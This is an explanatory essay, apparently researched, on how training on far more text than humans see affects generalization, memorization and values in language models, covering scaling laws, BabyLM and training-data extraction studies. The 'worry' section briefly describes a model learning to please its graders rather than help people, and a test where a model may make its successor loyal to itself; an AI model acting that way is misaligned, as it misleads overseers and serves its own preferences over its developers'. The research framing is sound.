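# Does training on more data than any human could absorb change what generalization and memorization mean for AI alignment?

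## The question and the terms it depends on

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn by predicting text, and developers train them on far more of it than any person could read. Dwarkesh Patel's essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* compares the roughly 200 million tokens (units of text a little shorter than a word) that a person takes in while growing up with the tens to hundreds of trillions for a leading model. AI alignment is the field that tries to make such systems act as the people who build and use them intend, including in situations that nobody tested. Much everyday reasoning about when to trust a learner comes from experience with people. A trainee who deals honestly with ten difficult customers will probably deal honestly with the eleventh, because ten customers are too few for the trainee to have memorized a response to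 every kind. It is much less clear whether the same inference holds for a learner that has already read about millions of difficult customers.

A model's habits may differ from a person's only in degree, as the result of a very long education, or they may differ in kind because so much data allows a way of succeeding that no person could use. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at SSI, seems to lean toward a difference in kind. In Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* he says "I don't think there is a human analog to pre-training", though he grants that this first stage of training has something in common with both childhood and evolution. Gwern's speculative essay *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* starts from the related oddity that a model can memorize whole pages after training on them once, which almost no person can do, yet people generalize more robustly and make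 fewer baffling mistakes.

The question is whether training on this much data changes how models generalize, what they memorize, and how they acquire values. These three parts may have different answers. For instance, a model could memorize in a way no person does and still learn its values from examples much as a child might.

### Tokens, parameters and loss

A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens before a model processes it. The tokens come from a fixed vocabulary, whose size the developers choose. The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six openly released models, gives about 250,000 entries for the five larger models and about 64,000 for the smallest. The smallest model therefore needs more tokens for the same text, so token counts from different models are only roughly comparable.

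The model itself is a very long formula full of adjustable numbers, its parameters. The largest K2-Horizon model has about 379 billion. Given a stretch of text, the formula yields a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the possible next one. Training then looks up which token actually came next and shifts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. The size of the error is the loss. For a text of $N$ tokens it is

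$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that really followed. With natural logarithms, a token to which the model gave an even chance costs 0.69, a token to which it gave one chance in a hundred costs 4.6, and a certain and correct prediction costs nothing. The largest K2-Horizon model went through 450,000 of these adjustments in its first stage, each on about 34 million tokens.

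A low loss on the training text could mean that the model has learned the general patterns of such text, or that it has retained that particular text. Developers therefore also compute the held-out loss, the same average on text they kept out of training. The two losses can change by different amounts. When the K2 Team halved the number of tokens per adjustment in three small trial runs, training loss ended between 2.7 and 5.1 percent lower, while held-out loss fell by at most 1.1 percent and rose very slightly in one run.

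An epoch is one full pass through a set of training data. Developers often choose the number of epochs separately for each source. The appendix of *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists each source's raw tokens, epochs and resulting "effective" tokens, so 10 billion tokens over three epochs would count as 30 billion. Repeating data can make the loss drop abruptly. In *Can LLMs learn from a single example?* (2023), the teaching group fast.ai reported training an already capable model on a small set of exam questions. The loss dropped from 0.8 to 0.5 after the first epoch and from 0.5 to under 0.2 after the second, but barely moved during the second and third epochs. The group suspected that the model was recognising questions it had seen only once or twice.

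### The three stages of training

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) document a small but complete example of how developers build an assistant. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters on corpora that differed in their AI-related content. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, each model learned to predict about 500 billion tokens of general web text. Midtraining continued next-token prediction on 50 billion tokens of more selected material: 25 billion from long web documents, 24 billion from a higher-quality mix, and 1 billion of multiple-choice questions, which prepared the models for the format of later tests. This stage also raised the amount of text a model could process at once from 2,048 tokens to 16,384.

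At this point the model is a base model. It continues whatever text it gets, and it will play an assistant if the text calls for one, but it isn't trained for that role until post-training. Tice and colleagues first fine-tuned their models on 2.15 million example conversations, with some of the multiple-choice questions mixed in, for two epochs and about 4 billion tokens. They then used preference training on 270,000 pairs of answers, where each adjustment makes the better answer of a pair more probable relative to the worse one. They did not use reinforcement learning, which commercial developers now use heavily. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a checking program or another model scores the result, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

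Larger models follow the same outline. The figures for Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, two open models, come from *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026).

| Model | Pretraining tokens | Midtraining tokens | Post-training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | 500 billion | 50 billion | about 4 billion, plus 270,000 preference pairs |
| Olmo 3 | 5.93 trillion | 150 billion | 45 billion |
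| SmolLM3 | 8 trillion | 3.2 trillion | 37.5 billion |
| *K2-Horizon*, largest model | 15.1 trillion | about 1.9 trillion | 330 billion, plus reinforcement learning |

The middle column is the least clearly defined. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that "midtraining" has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training. Mo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Mid-Training of Large Language Models*, treat it as a series of phases that improve data quality, adapt the learning schedule and lengthen the context. SmolLM3's figure of 3.2 trillion tokens combines two later training stages and a long-context stage.

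On these counts, post-training makes up less than 2 percent of the tokens for every model in the table. That share is a poor measure of the effort post-training takes or of its influence on how the model behaves. Reinforcement learning uses a great deal of computation for each score it yields, and Sutskever told Patel that, going by what people post on Twitter, developers now use more computation for it than for pretraining. Tice and colleagues observe that alignment research's focus on post-training assumes that pretraining leaves a fairly neutral substrate, a capable predictor with no particular character. In their experiments, about 1 percent of added text changed how base models chose in test scenarios, which counts against that assumption.

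The ratio of tokens to parameters also matters. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites the older rule that roughly 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of a fixed training budget, and reports that production systems now use hundreds to thousands because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. The 3.7-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model was trained on about 5,800 tokens for each parameter in its main network, a ratio at which a model cannot simply store its training text.

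### Generalization, memorization and values

Generalization means performing well on cases that were not in the training data. Some of these cases are of a familiar kind, such as a complaint that no customer has written before but that resembles thousands in the training text. Held-out loss measures how well a model handles such cases, since developers usually draw the held-out text from the same sources as the training text. Doing well on cases of a new kind is much harder. These cases are called out of distribution because they differ from the training data in some way that matters. For example, a model might have only drafted replies to complaints before being given the authority to pay refunds with nobody checking. Each complaint may look familiar, but the situation is of a new kind, so a low held-out loss is weak evidence about what the model will do.

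Memorization is information in a model about particular training examples, beyond what general knowledge of such text would predict. A model can continue "Monday, Tuesday" with "Wednesday" without having memorized anything in this sense, but general knowledge cannot explain how it correctly completes a stranger's phone number. According to the overview *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning*, classical learning theory implied that a model able to memorize arbitrary data should not be expected to generalize. Large neural networks do both, so a memorized passage does not by itself show that a model has failed to learn anything general.

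Values are the most contested of the three notions. Here, a model's values are its stable dispositions to favour some outcomes or ways of acting over others, across many situations. This definition leaves open whether the model has experiences. A single good answer is compatible with almost any disposition, so Tice and colleagues tested their models on thousands of scenarios. In one, the model must design its own successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or to the model's own preferences. They use the term "alignment prior" for the mix of aligned and misaligned behaviour that a base model produces when asked to act as an AI assistant, which is the starting point for post-training. They add that choices between two written options show what a model tends to pick, but not what it would carry out.

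### The worry

The three notions meet in an argument that many alignment researchers take seriously. It goes roughly like this:

1. Good behaviour in a test can come from a general disposition to behave well, or from training data that covered situations close to the test.
2. The more data a model has seen, the more test situations have close relatives in that data, and the harder it becomes to rule out coverage as the explanation.
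3. Coverage runs out. Deployment will bring situations of a new kind, especially as models gain skills and authority that no earlier system had.
4. Behaviour that rested on coverage has no particular reason to stay good once coverage ends.
5. So good behaviour in tests may not carry over to the situations where it matters most.

Sutskever's comparison of two students illustrates the first two steps. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel agree that the second student will probably have the better career, and Sutskever thinks that current models resemble the first "but even more". Contest results alone would not distinguish the two students. He also says it is hard to know how a model relies on its pretraining data, so any given mistake might just occur where the data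 gave little support.

The third step is close to the starting point of *Broadening the training set for alignment*, which is that if a model will encounter a wider range of situations than its training set contained, it will generalize badly in those far outside the set. The essay's remedy is to widen the training set so that it covers more situations, though still not all of them.

The fourth step needs more support, since training could have produced the general disposition. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that it did. It argues that most alignment techniques work by shaping the training data, and that many datasets that look right to a developer can also be fit by a simpler solution that is dangerous in other situations. The paper draws on a theory of Bayesian inference in which learning sometimes favors a simpler, less accurate model over a more complex, more accurate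 one. Experience is also less likely to correct a model's values than its skills. A model with a wrong rule about tax law will have returns rejected and can correct itself, but a model that has learned to please its graders, when its developers wanted it to help people, gets no such feedback.

The claim is that ordinary tests may fail to distinguish a model with good values from one whose training data has very good coverage of situations like those in the tests. This does not imply that models have bad values. The claim also depends heavily on what "coverage" means, and there is no agreed way to measure how close two situations are.

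### The hope

The same mountain of text supports an argument in the opposite direction:

1. To predict what people write, a model has to represent what they want, approve of and condemn, because these things shape what they write.
2. The text includes court judgments, novels, family quarrels and philosophy, so the resulting picture of human values is broad and detailed.
3. Later training therefore does not have to teach values from nothing. It has to connect the model's actions to an understanding that is already there.
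4. Making that connection should take far less data than building the understanding did.
5. So a little further training may produce good behaviour that extends as far as the understanding does, including to cases the further training never touched.

On this view, a large training set is an advantage, because a model that has learned the arguments of many societies has a broader basis for judging an unfamiliar moral case than a person who has lived in one town and read a few hundred books. *A "Bitter Lesson" Approach to Aligning AGI and ASI* holds that models trained this way understand human values, morals and ethics in great detail.

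The same essay, however, predicts that base models will be only about as well aligned as people are, and about as likely to act selfishly when cooperation does not pay, because human text records selfishness as faithfully as kindness. A model may understand a value without acting on it, just as a fraudster may understand honesty. The hope therefore depends on the third and fourth steps, that is, on whether a small amount of training ties behaviour to the broad concept or only to the training examples. Sutskever suspects that this link is currently weak. He calls a model's ability to learn human values fragile, along with its ability to optimize for them, and asks whether both are cases of unreliable generalization.

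A model could have both the broad understanding that the hope requires and the patchy behaviour that the worry predicts. To find out whether a model does, a researcher needs test cases of a kind that its training data did not cover. Such cases are hard even to identify when the model was trained on tens of trillions of tokens, most of them unpublished.

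## How much more data models see than people do

*The data black hole at the center of AI* estimates that a person takes in 200 million tokens, assuming about 2,000 words an hour. At that rate, 16 waking hours a day for 18 years comes to 210 million words. Patel's range for models, 10 trillion to 200 trillion training tokens, is 50,000 to a million times as much, so his phrase "close to a million fold" fits only the top of that range.

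*Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) gives bounds on how many words a person takes in. A child in a talkative home hears up to a million words a month, and a child in a much quieter one hears about 100,000. Reading two or three books a week adds another 10 million or so words a year. The table compares Frank's estimates with the training data of two models. DeepMind trained Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens in 2022, and the largest K2-Horizon model was trained on about 17 trillion tokens before post-training.

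| Person | Words so far | Chinchilla's data, as a multiple | K2-Horizon's data, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-year-old, quiet home | 6 million | 230,000 | 2.8 million |
| 5-year-old, talkative home | 60 million | 23,000 | 280,000 |
| 20-year-old, quiet home, no reading | 30 million | 47,000 | 570,000 |
| 20-year-old, talkative home, heavy reader | 400 million | 3,500 | 42,500 |

In 2023, Frank himself put the gap at up to five orders of magnitude (factors of ten) for children and at least three for the most literate adults. Training sets have since grown about tenfold, widening the gap. The multiples are slightly too high because the models' figures are in tokens and Frank's are in words, but the difference is too small to matter.

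These figures compare how much text each learner took in, whereas sample efficiency measures how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. A frontier model also learns dozens of languages, a great deal of programming and some case law from its data, which nobody expects of a 20-year-old. The raw ratio therefore probably overstates the difference in sample efficiency, though it's hard to say by how much. Frank also suspects that testing distorts the comparison, since researchers tend to give models complex reasoning problems and children simple tasks with plenty of help. He still expects a gap under fairer tests, because human adults pass most of the tests that models take and have encountered far less language.

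### Senses, genes and prior knowledge

Word counts leave out everything a child sees, hears and touches. Patel estimates that, with the senses included, a person takes in tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, which would shrink the gap to roughly a thousandfold. This estimate is uncertain because there is no agreed way to convert images into an equivalent number of words. By some counts of the raw signal from the eyes, a 12-year-old has already taken in more data than a frontier text corpus contains.

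The usual reply is that people who lack a major sense reason as well as anyone else. Blind people lack the sense that carries the most information, and deafblind people learn mostly through touch. Patel points out that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* says that deaf and blind people do much worse on language tasks but often have normal fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems). This seems to rule out sensory bandwidth alone as the explanation, though the senses may contribute something. A blind child still handles cups, falls over and asks for things, and Frank suggests that such experience gives words a meaning that a model has to work out from text alone. If so, a modest amount of the right experience might teach as much as a great deal of text.

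Children also choose some of their data by poking at things and asking questions, while a model in pretraining gets whatever comes next. In theory, a learner that picks its own examples can need exponentially fewer of them, which could account for the whole gap in data between children and models. In an essay, Gwern doubts this explanation because the things children choose to look at don't seem especially informative.

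Evolution might have done the equivalent of pretraining before birth. Some developmental psychologists hold that infants start with core knowledge of objects, agents and events. Patel responds that the genome can store far less than a model can. He puts the human genome at 3 gigabytes, of which 1 to 2 percent codes for proteins, while a frontier model's parameters take up terabytes. His figure for the genome is too high, since about 3 billion letters at two bits each come to less than 1 gigabyte. The genome is too small to specify the strengths of 100 trillion synapses, the connections between brain cells. Patel guesses that evolution found good settings for the learning process and good goals for it to pursue, and that a person still learns the knowledge itself within a lifetime.

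This reply answers the claim that people are born with something like a trained network, but it is a weaker answer to the claim that evolution supplied a good starting point. A few megabytes of well-chosen structure could enormously reduce the amount of data a learner needs, and nobody knows how to quantify the reduction.

An adult's prior knowledge is clearly very valuable, whatever its source. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured part of its value in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*. They built a small platform game in which a figure must fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and an angry pink creature. They then redrew the game in several ways without changing the rules or the shortest route. For each version, they recruited a new group of 120 online workers, told them only the controls, and asked them to finish quickly.

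Players took 1.8 minutes on average to finish the original game. When plain blocks replaced the pictures of the key, door and enemies, the average rose to 4.3 minutes. Nearly everyone went to the key before the door in the original, but only 42 of 120 players did with plain blocks. The average was 7.7 minutes when decoy blocks were added everywhere so that nothing stood out as an object, and 7.6 when every platform and ladder looked different, so that players couldn't reuse what they had learned about one of them. With all these cues masked at once, players averaged 20 minutes and 40 deaths, and their movements became almost random. So many people gave up on this version that the researchers more than doubled the pay, and many players said they could finish only by memorizing the level.

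An artificial agent that learns by trial and error should depend much less on how the game looks. Dubey and colleagues tested one on a simpler game, because the full game was too hard for the learning algorithms of the time. Hiding what objects meant, that they were distinct, or which surfaces were usable made no significant difference to the agent. It slowed down, by a factor of about two, only when similar things no longer looked similar, probably because its type of network has a built-in preference for visual similarity.

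The study is good evidence that some famous comparisons between people and machines are unfair, but much of the gap remains. In an early version of the simple game, people needed about 3,000 key presses and the agent about 4 million. When the game was redrawn to hide what the objects were, people needed 6,500 and the agent still needed about 4 million, so the ratio fell from roughly 1,300 to 600. The players still had a good deal of other knowledge, such as that things fall down and that games have goals, and no experiment on adults can remove all of it.

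Prior knowledge can also mislead people. In another small game, 30 people walked straight to a princess, which ended the game, and missed rewards hidden in the empty space. An agent moving at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### Would a larger model need less data?

Larger models do reach a given loss with less data, and the brain is very large. Patel sets its 100 trillion synapses against roughly 5 trillion parameters for a frontier model. If a synapse is worth about one parameter, perhaps models will become as efficient as people once they grow another ten or a hundred times. A formula known as the Chinchilla law allows a rough check. It comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which found that the final loss of a large set of training runs roughly followed

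$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, not the number of tokens in a text as before, and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$, about 1.69, is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited data. The fitted constants are $A = 406.4$, $a = 0.34$, $B = 410.7$ and $b = 0.28$.

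Training takes about $C = 6ND$ arithmetic operations, so on a fixed budget a larger model has to make do with fewer tokens. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) spells out how to find the best split. Replace $D$ with $C/6N$, differentiate the loss with respect to $N$, and set the result to zero. After multiplying both sides by $N$, this gives

$$\frac{aA}{N^{a}} = \frac{bB}{D^{b}}.$$

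At the best split, then, the size penalty is $b/a$ times the data penalty, or about 0.82 times. The two together come to $(1 + b/a)\,B/D^{b}$. Now let the model grow without limit. The size penalty disappears, so the model can reach the same loss with a smaller dataset $D'$ whose data penalty alone equals the old total:

$$\frac{B}{D'^{\,b}} = \left(1+\frac{b}{a}\right)\frac{B}{D^{b}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{D}{D'} = \left(1+\frac{b}{a}\right)^{1/b} \approx 8.5.$$

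Even an infinitely large model would reduce the data needed by a factor of only about 8.5, which Patel rounds to ten. This factor depends little on the exact constants. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) refitted the law on different web text with the two exponents set equal, and the resulting exponent of about 0.353 gives a factor of 7.

The saving is different for a model that isn't at the formula's optimum. A small model trained on far more data than the optimum, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls overtrained, has a large size penalty and a small data penalty, so it gains more from being made larger. The table applies the 2022 constants to three cases. The frontier model is hypothetical, with Patel's guess of 5 trillion parameters and a training set from the middle of his range.

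| Model | Tokens per parameter | Data saved by infinite size | Tokens still needed | Multiple of a person's 200 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla: 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 20 | 4.4 times | 320 billion | 1,600 |
| Small, heavily trained: 4 billion parameters, 20 trillion tokens | 5,000 | about 120 times | 160 billion | 800 |
| Frontier: 5 trillion parameters, 100 trillion tokens | 20 | 3.3 times | 30 trillion | 150,000 |

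Chinchilla's factor is below 8.5 because this fit puts the optimum at more than 20 tokens per parameter. The small model could save a lot of data, but mostly because it used far more than a larger model would have needed for the same loss. None of the three could get close to the amount a person sees. The formula predicts that an infinitely large model trained on 200 million tokens would have about the same loss as a compute-optimal model trained on 1.7 billion, which would be very weak by current standards.

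This estimate is uncertain. The formula has separate terms for model size and data, so it assumes that a bigger model gets no better at learning from each token. The 2022 paper took that assumption from general results about how fast optimization converges. If it fails for very large models, the true saving could be much larger. The formula also assumes that the model sees each token only once, while a person can think about a conversation for days. Finally, applying the formula to an infinitely large model is a very long extrapolation. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the Chinchilla formula predicts the loss of large training runs poorly when fitted to small ones, and that its errors grow with the difference in compute.

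The formula predicts loss, which measures how well a model guesses the next token. People are much worse at this than even quite old language models, yet they reason well, so the formula can't be used to calculate how much data a model would need to reason like a person. If the formula is right, though, I think it shows fairly clearly that adding parameters to the kind of model studied in 2022 would not close the gap.

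### Models trained on a child's share of text

A more direct approach is to train a model on as many words as a child gets and see what it learns. BabyLM, a yearly competition that began in 2023, does this. Entrants may use up to 100 million words in its Strict track and up to 10 million in Strict-Small. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen et al., 2025) reports that the organizers now also cap total exposure, counting repeats, at 1 billion words for Strict and 100 million for Strict-Small. A model can still go through the full dataset ten times, which no child does with the language they hear.

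The models learn a lot of grammar. A common test pairs two sentences that differ in one grammatical detail and checks whether the model gives the correct one a higher probability. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that the best model scored 81 percent after training on 10 million words and 86 percent after training on 100 million. Individual people score close to 90 percent. Most of the learning seems to happen within the first 10 million words.

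Models do much worse on rarer constructions. On tests of how statements turn into questions, a standard small model hardly beat chance, and increasing its training data from 10 to 50 million words didn't help. Children, by contrast, seem to reach adult-like syntax by about age five, after hearing around 50 million words. Training on text that resembled speech to children, rather than on Wikipedia, made no consistent difference. Bazin and colleagues take these results as a sign that models and children learn language in different ways.

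The 2026 results show the same unevenness outside grammar. In *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe a Strict-Small entry that was developed by an autonomous AI research system and had the highest overall score on the public leaderboard on September 8. They compare two of their models with eight leading entries from other teams. Scores ranged from 67 to 73 percent on the grammar test, from 17 to 29 percent on keeping track of where objects are after several moves, and from 36 to 41 percent on everyday physical common sense, where guessing would give 37.5. The overall score also rewards resemblance to human reading and word learning, so the leading entries are not necessarily the best at grammar.

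In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a new task from instructions or examples in its prompt. Charpentier and colleagues considered testing the 2025 models this way and concluded that they had too little training data for the ability to emerge robustly. They cite earlier work in which the internal mechanism behind it appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, or 12 to 25 times what a person gets by adulthood. Frank contrasts this with children who hear very little language but can still learn the rules of a new board game at school.

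Models trained on a human-scale amount of text can learn much of grammar, but so far they haven't matched the flexible learning that makes people seem efficient. BabyLM doesn't settle whether they could, because the competition's standard baselines have only about 31 million and 120 million parameters, and few entrants have much computing power. A leading laboratory that spent a frontier budget on training with 100 million words might do far better, though the Chinchilla law gives some reason to doubt it.

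### What the gap might mean

There are three main ways to read this evidence. The first is that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons. A teenager who learns to drive in 20 or 30 hours has already spent 16 years learning how objects and people move, while a driving network has to learn that too and then fit on a computer in the car. Text has been easy to get, so developers have had little reason to use less of it. When they do try, known methods help. For example, agents that learn a model of their environment and practise inside it have passed average human scores on a set of Atari games after about two hours of play. People who hold this view expect more such methods to close the remaining gap, mostly by using more computation for each real example. The experiment by Dubey and colleagues supports this view, and so does the fact that the storage argument doesn't rule out a good starting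 point from evolution.

Others think the gap points to a missing algorithm. They accept that a teenager's earlier life counts as training data, but argue that no known general-purpose program could drive as well as a person after the equivalent of 18 years of watching videos, reading books and exploring virtual worlds, followed by 30 hours of ordinary driving lessons. If one existed, developers would presumably have used it, since that would have been far easier than collecting billions of miles of driving data. But such a program might exist in outline and need far too much memory or computation for anyone to have tried it. The BabyLM results somewhat support the missing-algorithm view, because a difference remains when the amount of text is roughly equal, but they don't account for the rest of a child's experience.

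Patel argues that even after pretraining, models need far more teaching and practice than people do to learn a new skill. If pretraining merely caught a model up with everything evolution and childhood gave a person, the two should learn new skills at a similar rate from then on, and he thinks they plainly don't. An educated person doesn't need 100 professors to learn one more programming language, but AI developers, he says, pay at least hundreds of human experts for each skill, even one as narrow as turning old documents into polished Word files. In reinforcement learning, a model may attempt a single task hundreds or thousands of times, while a student would do a textbook problem once or twice.

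This version of the gap is the hardest to explain away, because it doesn't count the data that gave the model its prior knowledge. It does, though, use the amount of data developers buy as a measure of how much a model needs, and they may buy more than is strictly necessary because they want reliable performance in every unusual case. It also ignores in-context learning. A current model can often use an unfamiliar programming library after reading its documentation once, about as quickly as a person can. But that learning is lost when the conversation ends, unless someone keeps notes for the model, and lasting changes to the parameters still seem to take many examples.

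Patel doesn't think the inefficiency will stop AI from being useful. A developer pays for the training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions, so it can make sense to collect examples of every common task and train on them.

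## What counts as memorization, and what extraction studies show

A model trained on trillions of tokens could succeed partly by retaining some of them, so it matters how much of its training text it keeps. Researchers can't read stored passages directly from the parameters, so they prompt the model and check whether it outputs training text, a method called extraction. They disagree about which outputs count as memorized, and the choice of definition can change the measured amount of memorization several-fold.

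### Getting training text back out

*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard test for extraction. A researcher takes 100 tokens of known training text and gives the model the first 50, called the prefix. The passage counts as extracted if the model's continuation exactly matches the other 50 tokens (about 38 words), called the suffix. A single wrong token, such as a dash in place of a comma, means the passage doesn't count. The model normally runs with greedy decoding, always outputting the token it rates most probable, so each passage gets a yes or no.

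Probabilistic extraction replaces the yes or no with a number. More recent work, including *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026), uses the probability of the exact suffix $s$ given the prefix $p$. For a suffix of $k$ tokens, this is

$$P(s \mid p) = \prod_{t=1}^{k} P(s_t \mid p, s_1,\dots,s_{t-1}),$$

the product of the probabilities that the model gives to each correct token in turn. One pass of the model over the passage is enough to compute it, and the model doesn't have to generate anything.

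In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) prompted Meta's Llama 1 13B with a prefix from *The Great Gatsby*. The model's greedy continuation differed slightly from Fitzgerald's text, so the passage failed the standard test. But the exact text had a probability of 0.143, almost as high as the greedy continuation, so sampling from the model would produce it about one time in seven.

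Near-verbatim extraction also counts continuations within a few token edits of the original. Three such continuations of the *Gatsby* prefix, including the exact one, had a combined probability of 0.358. There are over a trillion ways to change two tokens in a 50-token suffix, so researchers add up the probabilities of the most likely variants and report the sum as a lower bound. For OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, counting near-verbatim matches raised the share of extractable Wikipedia passages from 1.42 to 2.57 percent.

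These tests share a weakness: a model may produce the right words because they were easy to guess. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) applied a 32-token version of the standard test to a family of open models called Pythia. The code samples often contained boilerplate, and the paper questions whether such a strict match provides a robust definition of memorization.

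### Leaving an example out

Counterfactual memorization deals with guessable text by comparing models that saw an example with models that didn't. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define it for a training document $x$ as

$$\operatorname{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}\big[M(A(S),x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{S \not\ni x}\big[M(A(S),x)\big].$$

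Here $S$ is a random subset of the training data, $A(S)$ is the model trained on it, and $M$ is the share of tokens in $x$ that the model predicts correctly. If models get 70 percent of a document's tokens right when they trained on it and 30 percent when they didn't, the document scores 0.4. A notice that all models predict equally well, whether or not they trained on it, scores zero. Of the definitions in use, this one comes closest to the general idea of memorization as information about a particular example beyond what general knowledge would supply.

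To estimate the score, Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models on each of three text collections, giving each model a random quarter of about two million documents. Each document was in the training data of roughly 100 models and missing from that of roughly 300, so the same 400 models were enough to compute a score for every document in a collection. In a collection of news articles, an announcement in capital letters scored 0.65, a report about a suspended student 0.28, and two almost identical notices about stock options 0.04 each. Other documents scored low because even the models trained on them predicted them poorly, often due to bad formatting.

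The experiment gives evidence about which kinds of text models tend to memorize, but not about how much a commercial model memorizes. Its models had only about 112 million parameters and went through their data 60 times, far more than is usual with a large training set. Nobody is going to repeat the experiment with frontier models, because it would require training hundreds of them.

*A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) proposes a check that takes less compute and needs only one model. It compares the probability of a suffix after its own prefix with its average probability after random prefixes from the training data, and counts the suffix as memorized only if the ratio is large. In the largest Llama and OPT models tested, between 55 and 90 percent of the passages that the usual criterion labels as memorized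 failed this check. About 40 percent failed even in a benchmark whose passages each occur only once in the training data.

The ratio filters out suffixes that are common everywhere, but not those that are predictable only from the text before them. "Wednesday" is far more likely after "Monday, Tuesday" than after a random prefix, so it would count as memorized even though the order of the days appears in any calendar. The range of 55 to 90 percent is therefore rough, and some of the passages that passed the check may also be guessable.

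### A quotation, a phrase and a phone number

The definitions of memorization give different results even in simple cases. Suppose a model's training data contains Wayne Gretzky's line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take" on thousands of pages. It also contains a private person's phone number and the sentence "The murder was committed by John Doe" (an example from Tiwari and colleagues), each on one page. All three are shorter than the standard 50-token suffix, so assume the test uses a shorter one. The table shows how each definition would classify them.

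| Text | Verbatim extraction | Probabilistic and near-verbatim extraction | Counterfactual memorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous quotation | Almost certainly succeeds | High probability, and misquotations count too | Near zero for any one page |
| Predictable phrase | May well succeed | Fairly high probability | Near zero |
| Phone number | Succeeds only if every digit is the model's top choice | Any probability far above chance is telling, but a near match is somebody else's number | High if the model learned it |

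Extraction tests count "John Doe" and a phone number alike unless they also measure how surprising each match is. Producing "John Doe" is evidence of almost nothing because the name is so common. But a model that hasn't stored an American phone number has about one chance in ten million of guessing the seven digits after the area code, so producing the right number even once in a thousand attempts would be strong evidence of memorization.

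The quotation is a harder case because most people would say the model has memorized it, yet its counterfactual score is almost zero. Removing one page leaves thousands of others that contain the line. If a developer removed all of them, the model would probably no longer complete the quotation. So documents with low individual scores can still have a large combined influence. This matters for alignment because a common view of how AI systems behave may be spread across many thousands of pages, none of which makes a measurable difference alone.

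### What the early studies found

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues published the first extraction study of a large language model, *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, in 2021. Early extraction work recovered phone numbers and usernames, among other things. Under the 2021 definition, a string is extractable if some prompt makes it the model's most probable continuation. Carlini and colleagues noticed that a prompt telling the model to repeat a sentence would make any sentence extractable, so they kept to short prompts. They still got many false positives, such as the numbers from 1 to 100 or "I love you" repeated over and over. To filter these out, they kept only text that was unexpectedly likely under the model compared with a smaller model or an ordinary compression program.

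Two years later, Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues reported in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2023) that extraction succeeds more often with larger models, with passages that appear more often in the training data, and with longer prompts. Each additional copy of a passage pushes the parameters further toward the same sequence. A longer prompt makes it clearer which passage should come next without changing what the model has stored, so the extraction rate depends partly on how much text the researcher supplies. The effect of model size is harder to interpret, because a larger model is also better at predicting text it has never seen.

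*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) cites earlier estimates that language models memorize between 0.1 and 10 percent of their training sequences. These are averages for particular models, datasets and procedures, so they may not apply to current systems. Still, 0.1 percent of a 10-trillion-token training set would be 10 billion tokens, or 50 times what a person takes in by adulthood, though much of that text would be repeated.

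### Whole books from commercial models

In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tested four commercial models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. They used eleven older books still in copyright in the United States, two books in the public domain, and one novel published in July 2025, after the models' training data ended. The researchers gave the models only a sentence or two from each book's opening and then asked for more. They counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost exactly and in the right order.

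Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced at least 94 percent of each of four books. *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984* are in copyright, while *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein* are not. The table shows each model's best run on the Harry Potter book.

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words |
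| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words |

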